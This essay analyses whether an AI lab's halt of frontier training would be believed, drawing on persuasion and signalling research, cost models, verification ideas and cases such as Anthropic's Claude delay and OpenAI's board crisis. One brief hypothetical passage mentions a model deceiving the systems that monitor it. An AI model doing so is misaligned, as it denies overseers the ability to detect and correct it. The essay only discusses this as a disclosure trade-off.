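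Astral Codex Ten's October 2026 post *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* lists three motives that critics suspect behind AI companies' warnings. One is hype, since warning that a product could kill everyone implies that it is capable enough for office work. Another is distraction from more immediate harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular is regulatory capture, meaning that rules against dangerous AI might leave the market to a few large, politically connected firms.

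The post calls all three clearly false. Its best evidence is that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all discussed the danger before they had AI companies to protect. Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI. Musk was giving similar warnings in 2014. The post adds that AI researchers without company ties are about as worried. In the survey it cites, over half of 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe.

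This is strong evidence that the founders believed what they said, and it should raise an observer's initial estimate that a halt is motivated by safety. It does much less to rule out other motives. A sincere founder can still run a lab that falls behind, and a company that needs a dignified reason to stop in 2026 can cite a sincere worry from 2013. The founders have also kept building the technology for years despite their beliefs, so something else in their companies has regularly outweighed the fear or redirected it. An observer who accepts every quotation in the post could still reasonably ask whether the company stopped because its last training run went badly.

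### Speaking against one's own interest

People can escape suspicion by arguing for something that would hurt them. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested this in 1966. Participants read an interview in which a career criminal argued that the courts should be either tougher or more lenient. Others read the same arguments from a respected public official. The criminal was about as persuasive as the official when he argued for tougher courts, but when he argued for leniency he persuaded nobody and may have pushed readers slightly the other way. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human*, a textbook chapter on persuasion, explains that people seem more trustworthy when they have nothing to gain.

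Bayes' rule leads to much the same conclusion. A criminal who wants an easier life will rarely ask for longer sentences, so when one does, the most likely explanation is that he is sincere.

A lab that asks for a halt, or stops by itself, would like to be seen as acting against its own interest, as the criminal was. But everyone knew what the criminal's interest was, and people disagree about the lab's. If they think warnings of doom are good advertising, the lab's warning looks self-serving, and if they think the lab was losing to its competitors, so does its halt. Individuals can probably show more easily that they are acting against their own interest. According to Astral Codex Ten, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. It is hard to find a selfish motive for that refusal.

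The experiment also measured whether readers changed their minds about the courts, which is different from whether they came to like or trust the criminal. Similarly, a halt might make people take the danger more seriously without improving their opinion of the company.

Most companies that do something public-spirited also benefit from it, and observers seem to judge them more harshly for hiding the benefit than for having it. Grier and Forehand proposed in *When Is Honesty The Best Policy?* that a selfish motive hurts a company only when it contradicts the motive the company has stated. Earlier research had suggested that consumers think less of a company when they believe it acts in its own interest. In an experiment published in 2003, Grier and Forehand varied how obvious the benefit to the company was and what reason the company gave. The company got its worst ratings when the benefit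 was obvious and it claimed to be acting purely for the public.

*The Perception of Deception*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the researchers surveyed 160 students at a university on the American West Coast. Grier told the magazine that consumers become sceptical because of "the perception of deception", not because of the good works themselves. Coppock (2003) concluded that when social responsibility benefits a company, its best strategy may be to say so openly. Scepticism did the most damage among people who had thought about the company's reasons before they rated it, and after a halt at a frontier lab, almost everyone would be thinking about the lab's reasons.

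A lab that announces a danger probably helps its reputation by also admitting what it gains from stopping, for example if its last model was late or money was getting tight. But the admission gives observers another explanation for the halt, so the halt might lose most of its value as a warning. In the earlier example, admitting that the last run had failed took the chance of danger from 53% back down to 10%. This problem did not arise in the experiment, because a charity still gets the money when a company admits that its donation is also good publicity.

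The students' response would also make some sense to a purely Bayesian observer. A company that conceals an obvious benefit has shown that it is willing to mislead, which is a reason to doubt the rest of its statement. But the experiment measured opinions of the company, and people can dislike a company for being evasive without changing their estimate of why it acted.

### When the message comes from a rival

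Rival labs and foreign governments are harder to convince. They may value a proposal less because of who made it, a bias psychologists call reactive devaluation.

In the best-known demonstration, from the 1980s, the psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger asked American pedestrians to assess a plan for deep nuclear cuts by both superpowers. Among those told it came from President Reagan, 90% thought it was either good for the United States or even-handed. The figure was 80% among those told it came from unnamed policy analysts, and 44% among those told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

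The effect also appears in people living through the conflict in question. *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports three studies run in Israel. In the first, Israeli Jews read a real peace plan that Israelis had written. They rated it less favourably when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from the Israeli government. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both devalued a Palestinian plan when they thought it came from the other side.

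The second study also found that people can devalue a proposal from political opponents in their own country. Jewish hawks, like the Arab participants, thought that a proposal from Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for their people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. By analogy, an American official who wants AI built quickly might treat a proposal from a safety-minded American lab as if it came from an opponent. The third study looked at whether people interpret the terms of a proposal differently depending on its source. Such differences seem a real danger for any plan to pause AI, because so much depends on terms like "verifiable" and "frontier", which a suspicious reader can interpret in several ways.

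Devaluing a rival's offer is sometimes reasonable. Someone who can't tell whether a plan is good should treat an adversary's support as evidence against it, since the adversary may have noticed something they missed. Under Bayes' rule, this evidence should carry more weight when the plan is harder to assess. Participants in these studies could read the short plans for themselves, so the author's name should have mattered less than it did, though exactly how much less is unknown. A pause in AI training is far harder to assess, because each lab knows things about its own models that the others don't. A rival would therefore have good reason to be wary even if its managers were unbiased.

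People can also become suspicious because of their own circumstances. Kramer (1994), in *The Sinister Attribution Error*, drew on research showing that people who feel under scrutiny overestimate how much others are thinking about them. They then read other people's behaviour as aimed at them and become more distrustful. The leaders of a rival lab who are preparing for a share sale, facing journalists and defending a safety record are under heavy scrutiny. They might take another lab's halt as an attempt to embarrass them, even though that lab had barely considered them.

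All this applies more to a proposal than to a lone halt, because a lab that just stops asks nothing of its rivals. The 80% figure for the unnamed analysts suggests that a plan for a joint pause would be better received if it came from someone who isn't competing.

### What the public thinks of AI companies

The participants in these experiments mostly judged strangers or companies they had no history with. They had one short description, nobody to argue with, and nothing to lose by being wrong. Much of the early research on corporate good works also used companies with neutral or good reputations. People judging a real halt would have seen years of news coverage and would hear commentators' explanations within the hour. Investors and governments could also demand documents. The percentages from these experiments therefore shouldn't be applied to a real halt, but the direction of the effects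 is more likely to hold. This is particularly true of the effect of suspicion, because AI companies already face so much of it.

In an October 2026 YouGov survey, 59% of people in Britain had an unfavourable view of AI companies, compared with 52% for arms manufacturers. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that opinion varied greatly with use. Among people who use AI every day, 41% were favourable and 34% unfavourable, while 76% of those who never use it were unfavourable. The same announcement would therefore reach people with very different starting beliefs. These figures don't show that using AI creates trust, since people who dislike the companies presumably also avoid the products.

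In a February survey of 5,119 American adults by the Pew Research Center, 59% distrusted companies on AI and 67% distrusted the government to regulate it, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Familiarity does not seem to have removed this distrust, even though Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of adults who use chatbots had risen from 33% in 2024 to 49%. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes to AI had cooled after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

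Anthropic's own survey of nearly 52,000 Americans had a similar result. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, according to Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer*. That number is more believable because an AI company has no obvious reason to publish it. A determined sceptic could reply that Anthropic did have a reason, since it favours regulation and over 70% in the same survey wanted the government to intervene.

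Few pollsters have asked about motives directly. CBS News came close in May 2026, when it asked 2,064 adults why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power for themselves and to replace human workers, though smaller majorities also accepted kinder reasons, such as scientific and medical progress. Many people must have believed in both sorts of motive, so the public may be more willing to accept mixed motives for a halt than labs assume. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reported a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults, in which 5% thought organisations representing their interests were driving AI development and 47% thought they were not.

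Despite this distrust, people worry about the danger that the companies describe. According to The Straits Times, 69% of Americans said in September 2026 that they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, and that 86% wanted independent safety standards for AI companies. People may have reached these views independently of the companies. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had already found that just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. Asked who should decide how such AI develops, respondents ranked the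 companies fourth, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientists.

Some evidence suggests that slowing down would earn trust. *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, by the nonprofit Just Capital, reports that a large majority of AI users supported a slowdown and said it would help build trust in the models. But they were predicting their own reaction to a slowdown in general, not to one announced by a particular company amid rumours about its motive. The best test would be to describe the same halt to several groups of people and vary only whether the lab had been ahead of its competitors and whether it admitted to a failed training run, but nobody seems to have done this.

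## What makes a halt believable

A lab can choose what kind of halt to make, even though it can't control what people already think of AI companies. According to signalling theory, which economists and biologists use to study communication between parties with different interests, it should choose a costly signal, an act that someone with other motives would find too burdensome to copy. In the best-known example, which the economist Michael Spence published in 1973, employers can treat a university degree as evidence that a worker is capable even if the course taught nothing useful, because less capable workers would find the degree too hard to be worth getting.

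### The price that separates two labs

Suppose two labs look the same from outside, but one wants to reduce risk and the other only wants profit. Let c be the profit a lab gives up by halting, and let B be the benefit of being believed, which might include public goodwill, easier recruitment and regulations that suit the lab. Either lab loses c and gains B by halting. The safety-driven lab also gains v, the value it puts on the risk avoided.

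The safety-driven lab halts if v + B is at least as large as c or, rearranged, if c − v is at most B. The self-interested lab carries on if B is less than c. A halt therefore separates the two labs when:

c − v ≤ B < c

An observer who knows these numbers and sees a halt can then be sure that the motive was safety. If both labs would act the same way, which is called pooling, observers learn nothing about the motive from the act. The table shows what happens when v is 60 and B is 50.

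| Profit given up (c) | Safety-driven lab's net gain from halting | Self-interested lab's net gain from halting | Who stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80 | 20 | Both |
| 100 | 10 | −50 | Only the safety-driven lab |
| 120 | −10 | −70 | Neither |

With these values, a halt identifies a lab as safety-driven if halting costs more than 50 and at most 110. Above 110, even a safety-driven lab keeps racing, so a lab that carries on may still care about the danger.

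A company sacrifices less by stopping once it has fallen behind. It might give up 100 units by stopping while it leads but only 30 after its rivals have overtaken it, so the later halt would be no evidence of its concern about safety, even if it was equally concerned both times.

The condition is awkward for anyone who wants to encourage halts. If governments and journalists reward a lab for stopping, B goes up. With B at 120, a self-interested lab would stop even at a cost of 100, so generous rewards produce more halts but make each one less informative. (Someone who just wants fewer labs training frontier models might be happy with that.)

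The table also treats B as fixed, but in practice it depends on how easily observers are impressed. Suppose observers start out 30% confident that a lab is safety-driven, and B is 50 multiplied by their confidence after the halt. For the table's halt with c at 30, if every self-interested lab stopped, confidence would stay at 30% and B would be only 15, too little to justify stopping. If none of them did, confidence would rise to 100% and B would be 50, more than enough to justify it. The outcome settles in between, with self-interested labs stopping about 29% of the time. Confidence after a halt is then 60%, and B is 30, equal to c. So a halt with a fairly low c can still be weak evidence if observers are alert to faking. In this example, it becomes worthless as evidence only when c is 15 or less.

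The cost also has to fall on whoever makes the decision. Directors who own no shares can wipe out billions of dollars of other people's money and lose little themselves. A founder who gave up a stake of that size would reveal more about their motive.

### Four ways to pay

Labs can gain credibility by taking on costs, at different times and on different terms. In October 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. The paper applies signalling theory to AI and describes four kinds of cost, drawn from research on how states make threats and promises. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

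| Kind of cost | When the lab pays | Whether its later conduct matters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A lab publicly promises not to train a larger model until outside evaluators approve its safeguards |
| Sunk | Now | No | A lab pays $1 billion to cancel an order for the computers it would have used for its next model |
| Installment | Later, often in stages | No | A lab signs a binding ten-year contract to pay for inspectors at its data centres |
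| Reducible | Now | Yes, it can recover some or all of the money | A lab gives $10 billion to a trustee, who returns it after three years if the lab has not resumed training |

CSET's examples concern policies broader than a halt. They include public commitments to test models (tying hands), large investments in testing facilities (sunk costs), long-term accounting for the chips in data centres (installment costs) and investment in models that are easier to interpret (reducible costs).

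Sunk and installment costs can show that a lab was serious when it stopped, but they give it no reason to stay stopped. Suppose that resuming would earn the lab 40. It can't recover the fee for cancelling the computers, so it resumes. If resuming would forfeit a deposit of 60, it stays stopped. Tying hands can work like the deposit, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough. Anthropic's promise to pause, which it withdrew in February 2026, carried no penalty except damage to its reputation.

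The largest cost of most halts is lost revenue, which does not fit neatly into any of the four kinds. Like an installment cost, it accrues month after month, but the lab can end it at any time by going back to work. Lost revenue is therefore the reverse of a deposit, because the lab gains by giving up, and so a halt expensive enough to be convincing will also be hard to keep going.

### Holding back Claude

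*Decoding Intentions* includes a case in which a lab gave up revenue. Anthropic trained a first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had come out. The paper argues that by waiting for another company to release a similarly capable product, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to provoke. The Decoder quotes the passage in *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

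"Decoding Intentions" calls Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude a costly signal because the company gave up potential revenue, and classes the loss as an installment cost. According to the paper, Anthropic was trying to promote responsible norms in the industry, not to recover the money later through a larger market share.

Few people noticed Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude at the time, probably because there was little to see. An unreleased product looks the same from outside whether its maker is being careful, is short of computers or hasn't finished the work. Anthropic was also a young company with no public product, and it publicly explained the delay only when Claude was about to come out.

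In one respect this makes the delay better evidence of motive. A lab that doesn't expect anyone to notice its restraint expects B to be close to zero, so even a small sacrifice is hard to explain as publicity. But Anthropic could still tell the story later, and the size of the sacrifice is uncertain. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a fairly low-key research preview, and its popularity surprised most of the industry. Until then, Anthropic probably thought it was giving up much less than hindsight suggests.

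The paper compared the delay with a less successful signal from OpenAI. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card, a report on the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Researchers interested in those risks received it well. But ChatGPT overshadowed the card as a broader sign of commitment to safety. It had come out four months earlier and had led competitors to rush. Google, for example, had created a fast track through its internal reviews.

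Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper came out. Sam Altman, the chief executive, objected strongly because he thought it was dangerous for a director to criticise the company while the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, was investigating it. Toner defended the paper as academic work, though she told the board she wished she had phrased things better. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that Altman tried to have her removed from the board that October. According to The Decoder's summary of an account in The New Yorker, other directors compared notes and realised that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly described his approach as "ham-fisted" but not manipulative.

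The board dismissed Altman the next month. Toner later said that matters had come to a head after the paper, as Fortune (2024) reported, but she also thought the press had greatly exaggerated the paper's role. Altman objected partly to who had written the criticism, so the quarrel was not just about Claude. Still, a lab that halts should expect some similar hostility, because any credit it gets for caution implies that its rivals are being careless.

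### When the price stops mattering

A signal may be convincing evidence of a lab's motives today without revealing much about what the lab will do in two years. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives two reasons for this. The paper is about states, and examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained the ability. This matters because an adversary that expected such a threat might attack first.

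One reason a halt may be hard to believe is the power-shift problem. A penalty large enough to restrain a country now may be trivial once AI has made that country much richer and stronger. Other states may also have lost the ability to punish the country by then.

Something similar could happen to a lab. Suppose it will lose a deposit of 100 if it resumes training. Resuming would earn it 40 today, so it stays stopped. Two years later, better chips and algorithms have raised those earnings to 400, and the deposit no longer deters it. Anyone who designs a deposit therefore has to guess how valuable the forbidden work will become.

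The other reason is that a state's intentions can change (the type-shift problem). New people may take over, or the existing leaders may change their minds, perhaps because power has become easier to get. Companies have this problem too. Most of OpenAI's board left within days of dismissing Altman. If there is a 15% chance each year that control of a halted lab will pass to someone who would resume training, the chance that this hasn't happened after three years is about 61%. An observer who is 90% sure that the current leaders intend to keep the halt should be only about 55% sure that it will last that long.

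Patell and Guest are particularly doubtful about sunk and installment costs. An aggressive state stands to gain more from looking restrained than a restrained state does, because it gets both safety from attack and the chance to dominate everyone later. It will therefore accept any cost that the restrained state would accept.

This means that B may be larger for a dishonest lab than for a sincere one. A company might plan to announce a halt, train in secret while its rivals relax, and return with an enormous lead. Suppose being believed is worth 120 to this company and still 50 to the sincere lab, with v at 60 as before. At a cost of 100, both stop. At a cost of 115, only the dishonest company stops, so a halt at that cost is evidence of bad faith.

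This plan is far-fetched for a company whose staff could expose it. Companies also have an advantage over states because they are subject to courts. A judge can enforce a lab's agreement to hand its deposit to a trustee, but no court can enforce such an agreement against the United States on behalf of China. Observers also don't need certainty. Patell and Guest think restraint is easier to demonstrate when adversaries were never sure the threat was real, because a modest increase in their confidence may be enough to stop them from attacking. A rival lab deciding whether to slow down could be similarly easy to reassure.

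### Sacrifice or evidence

Sacrifice is only one way to make a signal hard to fake. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) examines how AI developers can signal that their work benefits society, and considers how hard it would be to send each signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate. A statement of good intentions is very easy to fake, and observers learn nothing from it alone about whether the company will behave well.

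Rosenstock compares fakeable signals to the colours of frogs. Some poisonous frogs have bright colours that warn predators not to eat them. Harmless frogs can benefit from the same colours, but predators then learn to take the warning less seriously. By the same logic, every lab that describes a failed training run as a safety pause would make the next genuine pause harder to believe.

The paper recommends looking for signals that are very hard to fake. A signal that can be faked may still work if sending it requires a sacrifice that honest senders can bear. But the results behind that advice also depend on the same parties dealing with one another repeatedly, so that a sender's record can influence how others treat it. A lab can build such a record through short pauses, but not by closing, which it can do only once.

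A piece of fiction prompted a good argument about whether cost is enough to make a halt believable. At the start of April 2026, a writer posted an invented news report in which Anthropic, then worth $380 billion, stopped training new models but kept serving its existing ones. Analysts in the story thought the decision had cost the company between $150 billion and $250 billion, and AI-related public companies lost more than $800 billion in two days. Anthropic's official explanation was one sentence, which said that its safety techniques weren't yet adequate for models this capable. Governments took the warning seriously anyway, and five called for emergency negotiations. The story's conclusion was that nobody would lose $200 billion as a publicity stunt.

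Under the separating condition, a stunt would make sense only if being believed was worth more than $200 billion. A sceptic in the story suggests that the company wanted regulatory capture, through rules that would tie up its competitors for years. A company would be very reckless to bet half its value on getting those rules. It's more plausible that the managers thought the valuation was far too high, in which case they gave up less than the headlines suggested.

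Several readers didn't believe the world would react so well. One pointed out that Anthropic had always emphasised evidence, and would stop only if something specific had frightened it. Anthropic's 2023 *Core Views on AI Safety* called it essential to develop "compelling evidence" if large models turned out to be very dangerous. This reader thought a lab had already failed if its announcement left journalists wondering why it stopped. In the reader's view, the benefit of a halt would come from persuading other developers that they have something to fear, which a show of moral seriousness wouldn't do.

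Another reader said that if Anthropic made the announcement in the story, he would think the company was behaving irrationally. He described a more convincing pause, in which the company first tried every fix it could think of and asked independent evaluators to check its results. It would then present the evidence to other labs and argue to Congress that nobody knew how to build such models safely.

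The story's author conceded that the pause needed a better explanation, but defended the main point that the world would not ignore a leading lab that stopped. The author also thought full disclosure was unlikely because Anthropic had historically been too secretive.

The critics have the better argument about persuading other labs. A sacrifice can show that a company believes there is a danger, but people make enormous sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Suppose an observer is completely sure a lab is sincere but thinks frightened labs are right about the danger only half the time. The observer will be 50% confident that the danger is real, whether the lab gives up $20 billion or $200 billion. Only evidence about the danger itself could raise that figure. The author has a stronger argument about politicians and voters, who can't assess technical results and may reasonably ask what would make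 a company do something so expensive.

Evidence can also be convincing when the sacrifice is small. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model it withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Withholding the model was unconvincing as a sacrifice. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, pointed out that Anthropic's valuation jumped afterwards, and that two months later the company added some guardrails and put the model on sale. If withholding a model makes its developer more valuable, c is negative and any lab would be glad to do it. But Anthropic's main claim was that the model had found serious flaws in widely used software, and the makers of that software could check them. A model without this ability can't supply real flaws on demand, so the flaws are close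 to the kind of unfakeable signal that Rosenstock recommends.

Most dangers would be harder to demonstrate. A lab might have seen its model deceive the systems that monitor it, but a full account of how the model did this could help someone else build one with the same ability. CSET lists this kind of tension between transparency and security among the trade-offs of costly signals.

### The dismissal that OpenAI's board didn't explain

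One of the story's critics cited OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 as a warning. The case is a useful test because the board put the whole company at risk and published almost no evidence to justify doing so. Its statement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the directors but gave no examples. Even Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed as interim chief executive, reportedly couldn't get a full explanation.

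OpenAI's board did not give clear reasons for firing Sam Altman, so people soon supplied their own. Fortune recalled that this made it look as if "a bunch of clumsy amateurs" had wronged him. The board failed to win over the company's executives and employees, many of whom threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, and he was back in charge after four and a half days.

The directors did have reasons. For example, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three controversial changes to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. In May 2024, when the new board had been in place for months, Toner also alleged publicly that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without warning the board and that Altman had not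 told the directors he owned the company's Startup Fund.

Publishing all this in 2023 might not have changed the outcome. Employees stood to lose a lot of money if OpenAI collapsed, and each complaint seems fairly minor by itself. The directors may have expected people to judge the case by its weakest example. They may also have had legal reasons to say little.

The episode is weaker evidence about whether a sacrifice can persuade people. OpenAI's outside directors owned no shares in the company, so they were mostly risking other people's money, and a dismissal has more possible motives than a halt. A founder who stopped a profitable company would start with more credibility. But if they then refused to explain why, they would face the same problem as the board, because employees, investors and rivals would offer their own explanations, and many of them would have money at stake.

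### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could check much of a lab's claim that it has stopped training, if the lab let them. Inspectors could examine records of what the lab's computers have been running. Cloud companies that rent computers to the lab could confirm how much it was using. Electricity use would be less informative, because a lab can use the same chips to train a new model or to serve customers.

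A lab would first have to specify which kinds of training it had stopped, above what size, and whether it was still researching better training methods. If it promised only not to start large new training runs, it could still improve its existing models with further training and test new methods in small experiments. An inspector could then confirm that the lab was keeping its promise while its models got steadily more capable.

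Patell and Guest point out that reassuring an adversary about AI means convincing it both that the systems it knows about are harmless and that there are no others. Proving the second claim might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. Similarly, a single lab that halts has to show that its known data centres have stopped training and that it isn't training anywhere else. This should be easier for a company than for a country, because a frontier training run needs many chips and a lot of money, and suppliers, auditors and employees would probably notice a secret one. They might not notice if the lab quietly paid another company to do the work.

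Outsiders would also want to examine the evidence of danger. A lab could give independent evaluators the model and its test results and let them publish a conclusion without the hazardous details. The evaluators should try to reproduce the alarming behaviour and look for innocent explanations, such as a badly designed test. Rival labs could then run the same tests on their own models. If those models fail in the same way, rivals have their own evidence of the danger and no longer need to trust the lab that stopped.

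The evaluators could also report how good the halted model was, because a disappointing model would be another explanation for the halt. A lab that has been honest about why it stopped has good reason to want this published.

Precise promises make missing evidence easier to spot. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a forum post, argues that under Anthropic's safety policy at the time, some internal uses of a new model obliged the company to publish a discussion of its risks within 30 days, and that it had not done so for Mythos. Whether or not that reading is correct, outsiders could make the case because the policy set a deadline. Nobody could say when a lab was late if it had promised only to be open about its reasons.

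A penalty deters a lab from starting again only in proportion to the chance of getting caught. If training in secret is worth 40 to a lab and it would lose a deposit of 60 by getting caught, the chance of detection has to be above two thirds to deter it. If the chance is one half, the deposit has to be more than 80. Regular inspections would make detection more likely, so a lab could make a credible commitment with a smaller deposit.

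A lab could also make resuming slow and conspicuous. After a simple freeze, it can start again overnight, and outsiders might not find out until the next release. Even if it deleted the model, it would be almost impossible to prove that nobody kept a copy. If the lab sold its computers and let its data-centre leases lapse, it would have to spend months buying and renting replacements, and its suppliers would know long before the new model was ready.

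## When a halt looks like an excuse for losing

A lab that halts because it can't keep up has a reason to offer a more flattering explanation. If customers and recruits think it fell behind, they will expect its next product to be weak too. By saying that it could have kept up but chose not to, the lab can keep its reputation for ability and gain one for conscience. The halt also removes some of the evidence against this excuse, because nobody will see the model the lab would have built next.

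### People who explain a failure in advance

In 1978 the psychologists Steven Berglas and Edward Jones described a similar habit in individuals, which they called self-handicapping. People create an obstacle to their own performance so that a failure reveals less about their ability. A student who goes to a party the night before an exam can blame the party for a bad grade and take more credit for a good one.

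The excuse works, but only narrowly. Levesque, Lowe and Mendenhall (2001), in *Self-Handicapping as a Method of Self-Presentation*, gave 83 psychology students a survey that another student had supposedly filled in just before an exam. In one version, the student had studied at the library and gone to bed at midnight. In the other, the student had gone on from the library to a party, drunk too much and got to bed at 3 a.m. A grade report then showed either an A− or a D.

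Participants rated how much ability had to do with the grade, on a scale from 0 to 6. For the D, the average was 3.95 if the student had gone to bed early and 2.90 if the student had been drinking, so drinking did give the student some protection from having the D blamed on ability. But whatever the grade, participants thought the drinker was less competent in general and much less responsible. Levesque and colleagues acknowledge that some of this may just be disapproval of drinking.

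Rhodewalt et al. (1995), in *Self-Handicapping and Interpersonal Trade-Offs*, tested excuses that people merely claimed. Men judged performers who either made no excuse or said, before and during the task, that they weren't trying hard, felt anxious or had taken a drug that impaired them. The performances were objectively equivalent, but the men rated them lower when the performer had made an excuse. The claim of low effort is the closest to a lab's claim that it chose not to compete. Observers who heard it attributed the result less to ability, as an excuse-maker would want, but they also gave less favourable feedback than performers received when they claimed anxiety or made no excuse.

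Smith and Strube (1991), in *Self-Protective Tendencies as Moderators of Self-Handicapping Impressions*, also found that observers thought less of hypothetical people who had handicapped themselves. The excuses had the most influence on observers with low self-esteem and on those who didn't tend to make such excuses themselves. Executives who have explained away their own failed projects may therefore be hard to convince, though the study didn't measure this.

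A lab's halt is openly a choice, and observers might be expected to trust a chosen handicap less. Xiang, Gershman and Gerstenberg (2026), in *A signaling theory of self-handicapping*, tested this with 400 people and an imaginary game show. Contestants answered 20 questions and needed 8 correct answers to pass, but some had only a random 10 of their answers marked. Participants first rated contestants without knowing that anyone could choose this handicap. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave about 35 to a contestant who failed with 10 answers marked and about 17 to one who failed with all 20. When they learned that contestants had chosen, they lowered the handicapped contestant's rating by only 3 points in one experiment and 7 in the other. (They were adjusting their own earlier ratings, which may have kept the changes small.)

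Participants also played the contestants. When the aim was to look competent, they mostly chose the handicap when playing someone who would fail or pass either way, and avoided it when playing someone in the middle, who might fail because of it. A lab protecting its image would be similarly tempted to halt if it had no hope of catching up, or if it would still be ahead after a pause, because it would lose little. A halt is hardest to explain as image management when the race is close, as it roughly was among the leading American labs in late 2026.

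All these experiments included a performance to judge. A lab that halts is more like a student who doesn't sit the exam, and people may judge that differently. Still, the results suggest that a lab could convince people it hadn't failed and lose their respect anyway.

### Who would want people to believe it

Managers have the most obvious reason to prefer the flattering explanation for a halt, and they may believe it themselves. McCrea and Hirt, in *The Role of Ability Judgments in Self-Handicapping*, followed 158 psychology students through an exam. Those prone to self-handicapping reported less effort and more stress beforehand and did worse, yet the men among them kept a high opinion of their ability in psychology. A founder whose doubts about safety grew after a disappointing training run could likewise be sincere but mistaken in saying that the doubts came first.

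Investors would gain from the excuse only if the halt might end. Suppose a lab is worth 300 while it competes at the frontier and 100 if it only sells its existing models. If investors think it paused by choice and has a 50% chance of returning at full strength, they should value it at 200. If they think it can't keep up, they should value it at 100. Owners who plan to sell shares soon would therefore want the market to believe the lab paused by choice. If the halt is permanent, though, the lab is worth 100 either way, so they gain nothing from the excuse.

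Investors might forgive incompetence more readily than a permanent halt on principle. They can replace bad managers, and if doing so gives the failing lab a 30% chance of recovery, the lab is worth 160. They can't replace founders who stopped on principle and control the votes. So, at least financially, the excuse fits a pause much better than a closure. A company that uses a false explanation to sell shares also risks being sued by the buyers.

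Other people gain if nobody believes the lab. Rivals can recruit its staff more easily if they think the lab was losing, and officials who want AI built quickly can dismiss its warning.

### Google and censored search in China

Google launched a censored Chinese search engine, Google.cn, in January 2006. Four years later, Google announced in *A new approach to China* (2010) that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and had tried to get into the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists. It said that because of these attacks and a year of tightening restrictions on the web, it would stop censoring results, even if that meant closing Google.cn. That March, it began redirecting users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong.

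Google was clearly in second place in China at the time. Three days after its January announcement, the journalist Rebecca Fannin wrote in Forbes that "it's easy to give up if you've already lost the battle". Her testimony to a US commission, *China's Information Control Practices and the Implications for the United States* (Fannin, 2010), includes the column and puts Google's market share at 31% and that of its Chinese rival Baidu at 64%. She asked why Google would object to censorship now, after accepting it in 2006, unless it had realised that it would never win.

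By her own figures, Google was doing better than that. Its share had doubled from 15% in mid-2006, while Baidu's had risen from 47%. The gap had barely changed, from 32 percentage points to 33, and both had taken share from smaller search engines. Google wasn't catching up with Baidu, but its business in China was growing. Google also said it had changed its mind because of the attacks, which were new.

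The technology writer Sarah Lacy asked whether anyone believed Google would have done this as the market leader, according to Newser. She allowed that human rights had played a part but thought they were an afterthought. Even if she was right about what a leader would have done, it doesn't follow that human rights were an afterthought. Suppose leaving would have cost Google 100 as the leader but only 40 in second place, and that it valued being free of censorship at 60. It would then have left as the runner-up but not as the leader. If it had placed no value on being free of censorship, it would have stayed in both cases, so the principle was essential to the decision.

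openDemocracy took the opposite view, that the scale of the potential loss suggested Google was sincere. The immediate loss was small for a company of its size. Estimates of its revenue in China that year ranged from $250 million to $600 million, or about 1–2% of its worldwide total. Google also kept its researchers and a sales team in China, so it wasn't giving up all of that. What it mainly risked was future growth in a country that already had 384 million people online.

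In *Face-off* (Mangalindan, 2010), two Fortune editors argue by email about Google's motive. Roger Parloff thought Google had shown courage, because he couldn't see any payoff for many years. David Kaplan thought it had acted out of long-term self-interest. Google had publicly promised not to be evil, so giving in would have hurt it more than it would have hurt Yahoo or Microsoft, which had made no such promise. If Kaplan was right, a lab that has sold itself as the safe one has a selfish reason to halt that its rivals lack. But it has this reason only because it made the promise, and such a reputation is meant to hold companies to their promises.

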